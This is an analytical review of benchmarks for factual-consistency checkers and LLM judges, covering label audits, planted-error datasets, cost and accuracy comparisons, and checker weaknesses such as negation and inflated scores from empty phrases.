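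The headline score is the unweighted average of the rows, so WiCE's 358 claims count as much as ExpertQA's 3,702. AggreFact-CNN has only about 56 unsupported summaries, and changing the verdict on one of them moves that row by 0.9 points. MiniCheck-FT5 and GPT-4 are 0.6 points apart on average, but GPT-4 leads by 8 points on WiCE and MiniCheck-FT5 leads by 7 on ClaimVerify. For checking a search engine's answers, the ClaimVerify score is therefore more useful than the average. On ExpertQA, none of the 18 models in the paper scored above 60%. The scores alone don't show whether the task is very hard or the labels are unreliable.

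*MiniCheck* left out SummEdits and HaluEval, two large collections of planted errors, because errors that a model is told to make are unnatural. It also left out the biographies labelled for Min and colleagues, because the annotators may have consulted articles that a checker would not receive, which would make some labels wrong for this task.

### SummEdits: small changes to verified summaries

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) introduced SummEdits, a test set designed to make labelling cheap and repeatable. An annotator reads a document and a short summary, and discards the summary if it contains an error or is badly written. GPT-3.5 then makes many slightly edited versions of each remaining summary. The same annotator, who already knows the document, labels each version consistent, inconsistent or borderline. SummEdits leaves out the borderline ones.

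In one summary of a Shakespeare scene, Cominius warns that the banished Marcius's alliance with the Volscians endangers Rome. Replacing "alliance" with "collaboration" keeps the summary consistent, but changing it to say that Marcius is allied with the Romans and endangers the Volscians makes it inconsistent.

The method produced 6,348 edited summaries in ten fields, 37% of them consistent, for about $3,000. Laban and colleagues estimate that labelling natural summaries would cost twenty times as much per field, because an earlier dataset took half an hour of work per summary. Annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That figure leaves out borderline cases, and kappa was 0.82 with them included.

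GPT-3.5 wrote both the consistent and the inconsistent edits, and both stay close to the same original, so style should reveal little about whether an edit is consistent. But the errors reflect GPT-3.5's editing habits. Changed names or phrases appear in 78% of the inconsistent summaries, and words replaced by their opposites, such as "limited" by "abundant", in 48%. Laban and colleagues warn that relying on one editing model may favour similar models in the test. They tried several models, but most rewrote the whole summary instead of making small changes. Many summaries also contain several kinds of edit, which makes them easier to reject. Average balanced accuracy across the tested models rose from 59.2% with one kind of edit to 74.1% with four.

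*SummExecEdit* (2024) presents a harder successor to SummEdits. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote its errors, and a filter removed simple date changes, simple number changes, and swaps of opposites. But its consistent summaries come from SummEdits, so different models wrote the consistent and inconsistent summaries, and a checker could in principle tell them apart by style.

### Traces of planting

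HaluEval has a similar weakness. ChatGPT wrote its false examples, which are paired with correct ones, and a filter kept the most difficult (*HaluEval*, 2023). The collection has 10,000 examples each for question answering, dialogue and summaries, plus ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels. The paper acknowledges that the quality of the false examples depends on how well ChatGPT followed complex instructions.

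Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, used a version of ROUGE to measure how many words HaluEval's answers share with their sources. They treated more overlap as a sign of error, the reverse of the usual practice. This reached an AUC of 0.817 on question answering, compared with 0.795 for an entailment model, but only 0.563 on summaries, which is close to guessing. They attribute the overlap to ChatGPT being told to write plausible errors that stay on topic. Length probably contributes too, because the measure gives a one-word answer a low score even when the word is in the source, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than true ones.

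Answer length reveals even more about the label in PHANTOM, a set of questions about company filings. Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the faithful and the false answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, measured 15,443 pairs and found that the false answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. No false answer has fewer than 28 words, while at least half of the faithful ones have 25 or fewer. Rejecting every answer of 28 words or more would therefore catch all the false answers and pass at least half of the faithful ones, giving a balanced accuracy of at least 75% without using the filing.

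The link between length and errors isn't purely a by-product of planting errors. *The Illusion of Progress* also finds it in answers that a model gave without being told to make mistakes. But a checker that relies on length will still reject long, accurate answers, and testing it on a set like PHANTOM won't reveal this problem.

Attempts to plant an error can also fail. Chen and colleagues had a model write errors of nine kinds and verified each one separately. Between 66.3% and 100% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the kind. Controlling the kind of error reveals weaknesses that an overall score hides. Their first detector missed 5.3% of the errors of one kind and 46.8% of another.

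High scores on planted errors don't guarantee good results on natural ones. Laban and colleagues tested SummaC on 150 FactCC examples, most with errors made by a program. Its balanced accuracy was 96.8%, compared with at most 91.3% for GPT-4. On AggreFact's natural news summaries, SummaC scored 71.6% and GPT-4 scored 73.6%. One version of SummaC was trained on FactCC's altered summaries, which may explain some of its score on the FactCC examples.

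### Errors that people miss

Labels on natural text are less certain than labels on planted errors. Laban and colleagues examined 101 AggreFact summaries that were labelled "consistent" but that GPT-4 had rejected. In 80 of them, GPT-4's explanation was at least partly correct about a real error, which means that at least 6% of the dataset's labels were wrong. The check could not find errors that both the labellers and GPT-4 had missed, or sound summaries that the labellers had wrongly rejected. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard describes all its labels as expert-made, but Laban and colleagues call AggreFact crowd-sourced and its labels unreliable.

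Annotators find more errors when a model suggests where to look. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), people reviewed a model's suggestions and raised the number of marked errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Yu and colleagues report a much larger effect from a recheck of RAGTruth responses.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, also used model disagreement to find suspect labels. Four language models relabelled 160 examples from each of four datasets in *TRUE*, and two experts settled the disagreements. They found wrong labels on 16.9% of the summaries from Maynez and colleagues, 21.2% of the dialogue examples, 8.1% of VitaminC and 6.2% of PAWS. But in every dataset except the dialogue one, the experts sided with the original label more often than with the models, so a disagreement is a good reason to inspect a label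 but not enough to change it.

### The audit by Seo and colleagues

Seo and colleagues audited claims from 14 datasets, the eleven in LLM-AggreFact plus SciFact, HoVer and CoverBench. They first used Llama 3.1 405B to discard claims that nobody could verify without more context, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept." This removed about 42% of the claims, and a filter for near-copies of the source removed another 3%. After balancing supported and unsupported claims and deleting duplicates, they had 1,749 examples.

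Four large models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) each gave a verdict and their reasoning for every claim. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label. GPT-4o mini then used three prompts to judge whether the reasoning covered the whole claim, whether it led logically to the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only the 344 claims that passed all three checks went to people.

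Two of the paper's authors examined each of these claims to decide whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable. When both found nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong if both judged the reasoning correct, and the model as wrong if both judged it incorrect. The remaining claims counted as ambiguous. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims, so there was a second round to check for slips before the final count.

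| Outcome | Claims | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Seo and colleagues made ClearFacts, the set on which they tested ClearCheck, by correcting the 117 wrong labels and moving the 159 ambiguous claims to a separate set called GrayFacts. The table lists the main kinds of ambiguity, and the remaining 2.5% of claims fit none of them.

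| Ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The source mentions a photographer called Richardson, and the claim names Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company says that its tweet was a joke and meant no offence, and the claim says that it apologised. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The source lists a sound by its phonetic symbol, and the claim calls it the Spanish ñ. |
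| Numerical | 10.1% | The source gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198". |

Some of these cases are more debatable than others. Few readers would object to rounding 197.9 to "around 198", but whether the company apologised depends on what counts as an apology. Two of the strongest models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts.

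Much of ExpertQA's difficulty seems to come from vague claims and doubtful labels. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had a macro F1 of 78.8 on the 86 ExpertQA claims in ClearFacts, while balanced accuracies on the full dataset were 60% or less, though the two metrics aren't directly comparable. In a separate sample of 100 ExpertQA claims, the first filter discarded 63.

The audit found problems with about 16% of the examples overall. Seo and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't carry over to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the claims and people had inspected only some of them. Balancing can raise the error rate considerably. Suppose annotators label 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims, wrongly reject 45 of the supported ones and miss 20 of the unsupported ones. Then 6.5% of all labels are wrong, but 36% of the "unsupported" labels are wrong (45 of 125).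 A sample with equal numbers of each label would have about 19% wrong. Balancing may have had a similar effect on AggreFact-CNN, where few summaries carry the label "unsupported". The audit reduced its unsupported examples from 47 to 21 and increased its supported ones from 47 to 62. The first filter probably lowered the error rate by removing many ambiguous claims in advance.

### Does the audit favour large models?

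The audit changed the ranking of nine models, all tested without worked examples. The table gives their macro F1, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Before the audit | ClearFacts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 10.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 7.8 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 12.1 |
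| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 8.2 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, and o1 rose from third to second. Part of this change could come from how the audit selected claims. The auditors checked a label only when at least one of four large models disagreed with it, and each correction changed the label to match that model's answer. If MiniCheck disagreed with a wrong label that all four large models accepted, nobody inspected the claim, and the disagreement still counts as MiniCheck's mistake.

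Removing the ambiguous claims also helps large models. Against the original labels on GrayFacts, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 and MiniCheck had 30.9. Seo and colleagues find the low scores of large models unintuitive and suggest that datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. But a claim could enter GrayFacts only if a large model had disagreed with its label, so other large models were likely to disagree too. If macro F1 is roughly the share of correct verdicts, removing these 159 claims would raise o1 to about 79 and MiniCheck to about 78, which would move o1 from behind MiniCheck to ahead of it even if no labels were corrected.

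As precautions, Seo and colleagues left the four selecting models out of the ranking and changed a label only when two people agreed that the model was right. They acknowledge that the claims they didn't inspect may contain errors, though their preliminary experiments suggested few. Leaving out four models doesn't remove the bias if other large models interpret claims in the same way. Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which come from different developers than the selecting models, gained about as much as o1 and Llama 3.3. The audit therefore doesn't seem to favour particular model families, but it may favour large models in general. Inspecting a random sample of the labels that all four models accepted, along with those that MiniCheck disputes, would give a better estimate of this effect.

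The models' reasoning may also have swayed the annotators, who read it before deciding. Their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT but warned them not to trust it fully. The experts in the study by Nahum and colleagues saw neither the original labels nor the models' labels and still found many errors, so persuasion is unlikely to account for most of the errors found in such audits. But that study has the same selection problem, because it kept every original label that the models agreed with.

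The ranking also depends on which tasks go into the average. On the corrected claims from LLM-AggreFact alone, MiniCheck still scores slightly higher than o1 (86.7 vs. 85.4). o1's overall lead comes mainly from HoVer and CoverBench, where MiniCheck is weak.

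## How small checkers compare with large language models as judges

Seo and colleagues ranked o1 above MiniCheck on their corrected labels without giving o1 any worked examples in its prompt. Adding nine examples raised o1's score by three points. Details like this often determine whether a small checker or a large judge scores higher. The table lists four such comparisons, with one checker and one judge from each.

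| Test | Claims | Measure | Examples in the judge's prompt | Checker | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniCheck*, 2024 | 13,000, original labels | Balanced accuracy | None | MiniCheck-FT5, 74.7 | GPT-4, 75.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, January 2025 | 29,000, original labels | Balanced accuracy, tuned thresholds | None | FactCG, 77.2 | GPT-4o, 75.9 |
| Seo and colleagues, June 2025 | 1,590, corrected labels | Macro F1 | Nine | MiniCheck, 7B version, 81.2 | o1, 88.7 |
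| Si and colleagues, December 2025 | About 1,260, corrected labels | Macro F1, averaged over 12 datasets | None mentioned | FaithLens, 86.4 | GPT-5.2, 86.1 |

Scores from different rows can't be ranked together. Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous claims raised the macro F1 of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck by almost eight points, more than the gap between checker and judge in any row.

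### 2024: close to GPT-4 for 24 cents

*MiniCheck* compared eight LLM judges, all given the same instructions without examples, with small checkers at a fixed threshold. The table shows some of the results on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Cost of 13,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
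| Mistral Large | 73.4% | $90 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Gemini Pro | 66.2% | $5.24 |

Only GPT-4 scored higher than MiniCheck-FT5, by 0.6 points, and it cost more than 400 times as much. GPT-3.5, a cheaper judge, scored slightly lower than AlignScore and still cost over 20 times as much.

The judges' costs are API bills, while the checkers' costs are for GPU time at $0.80 an hour. At that rate, $0.24 pays for 18 minutes, so MiniCheck-FT5 checked about 12 claims a second. The $0.24 excludes idle time on a rented GPU, which matters a great deal to a small service.

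Users can also reduce the cost of an LLM judge by sending it a whole summary at once instead of one sentence at a time. On the TofuEval summaries, this cut GPT-4's cost from $16.70 to $6.72. Its balanced accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.3% on interviews and fell from 79.9% to 79.7% on council meetings. The saving depends on all the sentences sharing one source document. In retrieval-based answers, each sentence often has its own passages, and the judge still has to process all of them.

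Newer LLM judges still trailed a small checker at first. On the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 overtook the GPT-4 models of the time, but the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored higher than all of them. These judges weren't given examples either.

### What tuned thresholds do to the comparison

FactCG's lead over GPT-4o depends on the thresholds that Lei and colleagues tuned for each dataset. The table compares the tuned results with those for a single threshold of 0.5.

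| Model | Threshold 0.5 | Tuned for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, convolution | 61.0% | 69.8% |
| AlignScore | 70.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 75.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 75.9% |

Tuning the threshold helps all four checkers, SummaC the most. GPT-4o's score stays the same because it answers yes or no, so it has no threshold to tune. A developer could set a threshold on a judge's probability for "yes" and tune that, but LLM-AggreFact notes that the strongest language models gain little from it.

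Two-fifths of FactCG's gain from tuning comes from WiCE, where its score rises from 74.2% to 80.9%. After tuning, most of FactCG's lead over GPT-4o comes from ClaimVerify, a dataset of sentences from search engines' answers, where FactCG scores 78.3% and GPT-4o 69.0%. On the other ten datasets, FactCG leads by less than half a point on average. Lei and colleagues tested whether FactCG's lead over MiniCheck could be due to chance, but they report no such test for its lead over GPT-4o.

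A company that has already labelled claims from its own documents can realistically use them to tune a checker's threshold, but it could also put some of them in a judge's prompt as examples. A test that uses labelled claims only for the checker therefore underrates the judge.

### Nine worked examples

Seo and colleagues gave the judges that kind of help with nine examples, taken from ANLI and their own synthetic claims rather than from the test datasets. The document supported the claim in three examples, contradicted it in three, and did neither in the other three. Large models drafted step-by-step reasoning for each example, and the researchers checked and refined it.

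The examples improved 11 of the 12 judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to be the exception, based on its scores on the separate groups of claims. The choice of examples mattered little. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with five different sets, compared with 83.3 without any examples.

The next table gives macro F1 on the corrected labels. The last row also includes SciFact, a small set of scientific claims.

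| Claims | MiniCheck, 7B version | o1, no examples | o1, nine examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.9 |
| HoVer | 76.8 | 84.6 | 87.9 |
| CoverBench | 60.0 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| All | 81.2 | 85.4 | 88.7 |

(The group scores come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 59.3 and 75.1 for CoverBench.)

With examples, o1 beat MiniCheck by 7.5 points. About three-fifths of that gap comes from HoVer and CoverBench, which supply a third of the claims. On CoverBench, o1 led by 22 points without examples and did slightly worse with them, so its advantage there comes from the model and not the prompt. On the more ordinary claims of LLM-AggreFact, o1 trailed MiniCheck until it had examples. It probably learned from them what the annotators count as support, as Llama 3.1 405B did.

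The largest gains fit this explanation. On LFQA, a set of sentences from long answers, examples raised GPT-4o from 82.4 to 95.5, while MiniCheck scored 93.3. On ClaimVerify, where checkers had clearly beaten GPT-4 and GPT-4o, examples raised GPT-4o from 84.3 to 92.0, above MiniCheck's 88.6. Each dataset has only about 90 claims, so GPT-4o's final leads over MiniCheck amount to two or three verdicts, but its gains from the examples are much larger.

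The label correction method may favour large models, but it can't explain their whole lead. On the original labels, o1 with examples still led MiniCheck by 84.6 to 81.6 on LLM-AggreFact and by 73.6 to 57.2 on CoverBench.

The two prompts also give different instructions, which is a bigger complication. The one without examples tells the judge to accept a statement that the document strongly implies, while the one with examples tells it to reject a statement if any of its information is missing from the document. Of the 159 claims that the audit set aside as ambiguous, o1 accepted about 86% with the first prompt and 60% with the second, close to MiniCheck's 56%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the stricter instructions rather than the examples. Seo and colleagues varied the examples but not the instructions, so their results can't separate the two effects.

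Size still affects how well small judges score. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about as large as this version of MiniCheck, scored well below MiniCheck's 81.2, with 67.2 without examples and 73.9 with them. Qwen2.5 32B matched MiniCheck without examples and reached 83.9 with them.

### FaithLens and GPT-5.2

Si and colleagues report that FaithLens outperformed GPT-5.2. The table shows macro F1 scores and the cost of checking about 1,200 claims.

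| Model | Macro F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning mode | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 80.7 | Not given |

FaithLens's average lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 is too small, on so few claims, to show that it is the better model. Eleven of the 12 datasets have between 83 and 93 claims each, so changing one verdict in any of them moves its score by about 1.1 points and the overall average by about 0.09. Three or four changed verdicts could therefore erase the lead. If the two models disagree on 15% of the claims, chance alone could easily move the gap by two points in either direction. GPT-5.2 was ahead on seven datasets and FaithLens on four, with a tie on HoVer. FaithLens has the higher average mainly because of two sets of summaries, including those of council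 meetings, where it leads by 87.2 to 79.8.

The test probably understates what GPT-5.2 can do, although a tie at less than a hundredth of the cost would still be impressive. Si and colleagues mention no worked examples in describing how they tested the judges. Older judges given examples have scored higher than FaithLens on the same 12 datasets, with o1 averaging 90.3 and GPT-4o 88.3 across the per-dataset scores that Seo and colleagues report. Examples might help GPT-5.2 less, since they didn't help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but showing that a checker matches the best available judge requires giving that judge a good prompt. The 12 datasets also leave out CoverBench, the hardest material for small checkers in the earlier test.

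FaithLens's lead over MiniCheck may be much smaller than the table suggests. Si and colleagues copied the scores of models that Seo and colleagues had already tested, and they say that all scores refer to the corrected labels. But MiniCheck's scores on the corrected labels average 85.1 over these datasets, not the 80.7 that Si and colleagues report. The copied scores look much more like results on the original labels. On those labels, MiniCheck scored 81.6 on LLM-AggreFact and 75.2 on HoVer, and Si and colleagues list about 81 and 74.9. The scores for o1 and GPT-4o show the same pattern. If FaithLens benefited from the corrected labels and MiniCheck didn't, FaithLens's real lead is nearer one point than six. The comparison with GPT-5.2 doesn't have this problem, because Si and colleagues ran both models themselves.

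The price of the strongest judges has not fallen since 2024. GPT-4 cost about 0.8 cents per claim in the first test, and GPT-5.2 costs about 1.3 cents. But cheaper judges have become much better. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within two points of GPT-5.2 at a tenth of a cent per claim, so it is worth comparing a small checker with that model as well as with the most expensive one.

### Comparisons on synthetic errors

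Test sets with planted errors are less useful for choosing between a checker and a judge. SummaC beat GPT-4 on errors inserted by a program but lost to it on natural summaries (see the previous section). *MiniCheck* tested small checkers on 2,000 held-out examples from each of its synthetic procedures, but compared them only with each other.

In June 2026, Faujdar and Kadvani examined how well detectors can do on an ordinary laptop without a GPU. On HaluEval, they tested word overlap, two measures of similarity in meaning, a 184-million-parameter entailment model, and a combination of the entailment model and one of the similarity measures. For each of three tasks, they set thresholds on 1,000 examples and tested on 2,000 others. The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

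| Detector | Answers | Dialogue | Summaries | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.817 | 0.612 | 0.563 | About 900 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.736 | 0.656 | 0.528 | About 58 |
| Entailment model | 0.795 | 0.713 | 0.567 | About 3.9 |
| Entailment and similarity combined | 0.873 | 0.749 | 0.574 | About 3.7 |

The poor results on summaries come partly from the set-up. The entailment model received only the first 800 characters of each document, although half of the documents were longer than 3,458 characters. Raising the limit to 1,600 characters increased the model's AUC from 0.567 to 0.629. At 3,200 characters the AUC fell to 0.577, because many inputs then exceeded the model's configured length. Splitting the document into chunks and the summary into sentences, then averaging each sentence's best score across the chunks as SummaC does, gave an AUC of 0.683. Taking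 the lowest sentence score instead gave 0.633. Chunking needs about 20 times as many model runs, which would take roughly five seconds per summary on the same laptop.

Faujdar and Kadvani recommend the combined detector for answers and dialogue. For answers outside HaluEval, this advice is risky, and the entailment model alone is safer. The combined score for answers gives similarity 60% of the weight and, like the word-overlap measure, treats it as a sign of error. In ordinary use, a faithful answer often repeats its source, and this detector would count the repetition against it.

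This benchmark includes no large judges and leaves out MiniCheck, AlignScore and HHEM, so it can't settle whether small checkers match large judges. It shows roughly what a user can get from free models on a laptop.

### When each choice pays

In tests with natural errors, small checkers have matched large judges on ordinary summaries and retrieved answers, but the judges had instructions without examples, and the newest was GPT-5.2. Large models have improved considerably since then, while released checkers have stayed the same. Anyone choosing today should therefore test current models on their own labelled claims, with a few examples in the prompt. About 300 claims would be enough to detect a gap of five points, but not a gap of two.

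The number of claims checked has the clearest effect on cost. Renting a GPU around the clock at $0.80 an hour costs $19.20 a day, no matter how much it is used. At 1.3 cents per claim, GPT-5.2 costs that much after about 1,500 claims, while DeepSeek-V3.2 does so after about 19,000. For a service that gives 5,000 eight-sentence answers a day, checking all 40,000 sentences would cost about $510 a day with GPT-5.2, $40 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and $19.20 with a checker on one GPU. A team that audits a few hundred sentences a week would save almost nothing by running its own checker, and a judge is easier to set up. Worked examples raise the judge's cost somewhat because they make every prompt longer.

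**Delay** matters when a service checks an answer before showing it, but not in an overnight audit. MiniCheck-FT5 and FactCG return a score without generating text, so they can check a typical answer in a second or two. Judges that reason at length take longer, and so does FaithLens, which writes its reasoning and an explanation before each verdict.

Some medical, legal and company documents are too private to send to outside services, but an organisation with enough hardware can run a large judge such as Qwen2.5 32B or Llama 3.3 70B itself. With worked examples, these two models scored 83.9 and 84.8 on the corrected labels, compared with 81.2 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The small checker is the better option when the only hardware is a single modest GPU or a laptop.

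The strongest reason to pay for a large language model as a judge is that small checkers make too many errors on difficult claims to be worth the savings. On claims about financial tables and structured data, MiniCheck's macro F1 is 60, not far above guessing, and o1 scores around 20 points higher with or without examples. ClearCheck narrows this gap through special training but still scored only 68 or 69 on the same claims.

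A service can also run a small checker first and send only the claims it flags to a large model. In the invented example from the start, the checker flags 150 of 1,000 claims, 60 of them correctly. Sending those 150 to GPT-5.2 would cost about $1.90, compared with $12.75 for all 1,000, and would remove many of the 90 false alarms. The 40 unsupported claims that the checker passed would never reach GPT-5.2, so this arrangement helps when a checker raises too many false alarms but not when it misses many errors.

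## What checkers get wrong

Checkers tend to pass unsupported claims that repeat the source's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrase it.

### Shared wording

Godbole and Jia measured this with ROUGE-2 precision, which is based on matching word pairs. Suppose the footbridge article contains the sentence "Hallam Civil, which will build the bridge, paid a safety fine in 2019". A claim that repeats this sentence but changes the year to 2021 is unsupported, yet 11 of its 12 word pairs match. The claim "The future builder was once penalised over safety" is supported, but none of its word pairs match.

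One study tested three MiniCheck models and two LLM judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the validation claims of LLM-AggreFact. It grouped the claims by task and split each group into five bins by overlap with the source text. In summaries and long answers, the models caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. All five also wrongly rejected more of the supported claims when overlap was low. Because the judges had the same weakness, the checkers' small size isn't the cause.

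In the financial answers that *Beyond Binary Detection* examines, any word-overlap cut-off that caught most of the false answers would also reject many good paraphrases. Overlap works on average, with a median score of 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for false ones. But the faithful answers fell into two groups, near-quotations and loose paraphrases, and a quarter of them scored 0.150 or less, compared with 0.241 or less for the lowest quarter of false answers.

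Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small neural network to predict human labels from such surface cues alone, including word overlap, the share of names that appear in the source, and how much shorter the summary is. They called a case easy if the network was confident and right, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium if it was unsure. They then ran six metrics on the cases: QuestEval, the convolution version of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck-FT5, GPT-4o-mini as a judge, and UniEval, a T5 model that answers yes-or-no questions about a summary.

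Every metric had its highest AUC on the easy cases and struggled on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC already dropped sharply on the medium cases, where the other four dropped less. But the test probably exaggerates the problem. Hard cases are by definition the ones where surface cues suggest the wrong label, so any metric whose scores correlate with those cues will do worse on them. Mislabelled cases also tend to be classed as hard. If an annotator wrongly marked a copied sentence as unsupported, the network would confidently predict the opposite label, and so would a perfect checker.

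Sorting claims in either way also can't show whether a model relies on wording or some claims are just harder to check, because a changed year in a copied sentence is easy to overlook and a loose paraphrase takes more work to verify. Separating the two explanations requires rewording claims without changing their meaning.

### Harmless edits and real corrections

Ramprasad and Wallace tested metrics on GenAudit, a dataset in which people found errors in summaries and corrected them with as few changes as possible. A metric's score should rise after a correction. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the uncorrected summaries in ways that shouldn't affect accuracy, such as paraphrasing them, simplifying them or reordering their sentences. These changes should leave the score about the same.

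The corrections did not raise SummaC's scores and made no meaningful difference to QuestEval's. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck responded to corrections, but some harmless edits moved the specialised metrics' scores by as much or more. Only GPT-4o-mini consistently scored the corrected summaries higher while changing its scores little after harmless edits. Because the harmless edits didn't change the facts, these results are better evidence of reliance on wording than the sorted claims are.

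MiniCheck and UniEval had particular trouble with negation. They often gave a summary a lower score after it was reworded with negations, even when the meaning stayed nearly the same. For example, one summary said that the author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said that the author did not realise the test was not on that day.

Mujahid and colleagues found much larger drops on long documents. The table gives the mean scores of the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. The last column shows how often an entailment model classified the negated summary as contradicting the original.

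| Summaries of | Original | Six other rewrites | Negated | Contradiction rate, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.85 | 0.40 | 56% |
| Science fiction | 0.56 | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.30 | 68% |
| Computer science papers | 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.39 | 0.19 | 54% |

For the other rewrites, the contradiction rate never exceeded 5.2%. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a sentence can look contradictory in isolation while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in one of their own examples, the original says that certain programs learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the supposedly equivalent version says that they do not. MiniCheck should reject that sentence. It probably does have trouble with negation, given the fairer example about the test date, but less than the drop from 0.84 to 0.40 suggests.

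### Text that adds nothing

A checker that averages over sentences will also raise its score when a summary gets longer without getting better. Take the footbridge summary with the invented fine, whose two sentences scored 0.92 and 0.45, for a mean of 0.685. If the writer then copies an irrelevant sentence from the article and it scores 0.99, the mean becomes

(0.92 + 0.45 + 0.99) / 3 = 0.787

The invented fine is still there. Ten copied sentences would bring the mean to 0.94. The minimum would stay at 0.45 throughout.

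When Ramprasad and Wallace added unrelated source sentences to summaries with errors, most metrics' scores rose about as much as they did after a real correction, or more. QuestEval and GPT-4o-mini were the exceptions.

Checkers can score text with no content higher than a real summary. One test used the fragment "the document discusses", found by searching the highest-scoring summaries for common word pairs, and a second phrase asserting that the summary agrees with the document. With SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, either phrase alone scored over 0.2 higher on average than the summary it replaced. Adding the phrases to the end of summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, often more than replacing a small summarising model with a much larger one did.

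Averaging explains some of the examples. MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a claim that water has "structural memory", 0.98 to "the document discusses", and 0.49, the mean, to the two combined. AlignScore's results must have another cause as well. It gave 0.33 to a claim about the release of the PlayStation 4 and 0.93 to the added assertion, which would average 0.63, but it gave the combination 0.76.

Reading the sentence scores separately, or using the lowest one, therefore removes the effect in the MiniCheck example, but it wouldn't fully protect AlignScore users. It also doesn't explain why an empty phrase scores 0.98. One possible reason is that checkers are trained on sentences that make claims, so they never learn how to score one that doesn't.

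### What a judge already knows

GPT-4o-mini performed best on edits and added text, but a large model's background knowledge can interfere when the source is wrong or out of date. In the earlier example, where a paragraph misprints the release year of George Harrison's album, a judge trained on text with the correct year might reject a summary that faithfully repeats the wrong one.

Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge on ConflictBank, which pairs facts from Wikipedia with false versions and with documents altered to support the false versions. When the document was altered, the judge should have scored the false but supported summary above the true but unsupported one. It got the order wrong in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents, where the supported summary was also the true one. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries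 was also smaller for altered documents, so a threshold could misclassify more summaries.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models more harshly. They gave each model a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and counted a candidate as correct if it matched the new reference. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, where guessing would give 50%.

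| Judge | Original reference | Randomly swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the mistakes were rejections of answers that matched the swapped reference. The judges' own knowledge seems to be the cause, because the drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with that knowledge. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

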